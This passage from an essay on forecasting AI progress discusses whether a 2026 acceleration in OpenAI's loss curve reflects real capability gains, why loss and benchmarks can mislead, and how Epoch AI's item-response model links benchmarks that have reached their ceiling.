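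The size of the change is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz relays philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the way OpenAI measured the curve could explain its shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

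A real break could also have a less dramatic explanation. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and extending it to 2028 would be a mistake. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation, though the two companies used different test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

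Loss has been an unreliable measure of capability. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models from that period in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet o3 scored 149 for capability, against 127 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning accounts for a large part of that difference, and Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on that stage of training. Then in 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but according to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a change in trend at that time.

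METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark results can improve while loss stays flat. If that is right, a panel that forecast loss in 2023 would have learned little about the rise of reasoning models. A panel forecasting capability indexes in 2026 could miss a change in pretraining that shows up in later systems.

### Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

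A benchmark can also stop measuring progress while AI systems keep improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the ceiling within two years of release. A four-year forecast of a new benchmark's score may therefore test little more than whether the forecaster expected a score near 100 percent.

Epoch AI gets around this for mathematics by putting several benchmarks on one scale. Its model gives each AI system $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $b_j$. The chance of a correct answer is

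$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. With $a_j=1$, a system whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent. But a system already three units above the difficulty is right 95 percent of the time, and another unit brings it only to 98 percent. Easy questions therefore say little about the strongest systems, and the estimate of their ability has to come from harder ones. Systems that have answered both easy and hard questions connect the two sets.

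A panel could forecast such an index many years ahead, because the index has no fixed ceiling as long as someone keeps adding harder questions. But people will write those questions after the panel has made its forecasts, and their choices will affect the result. The index could keep rising quickly if the new questions are mostly mathematics and code, but the same AI systems could look much less advanced if the questions require more judgment, as some of the tasks METR added in November 2026 do. The organizers can reduce this problem by stating in advance how they will choose new questions and by keeping some old ones in every edition, but in 2026 they can't write the questions that will be hard for AI in 2036.
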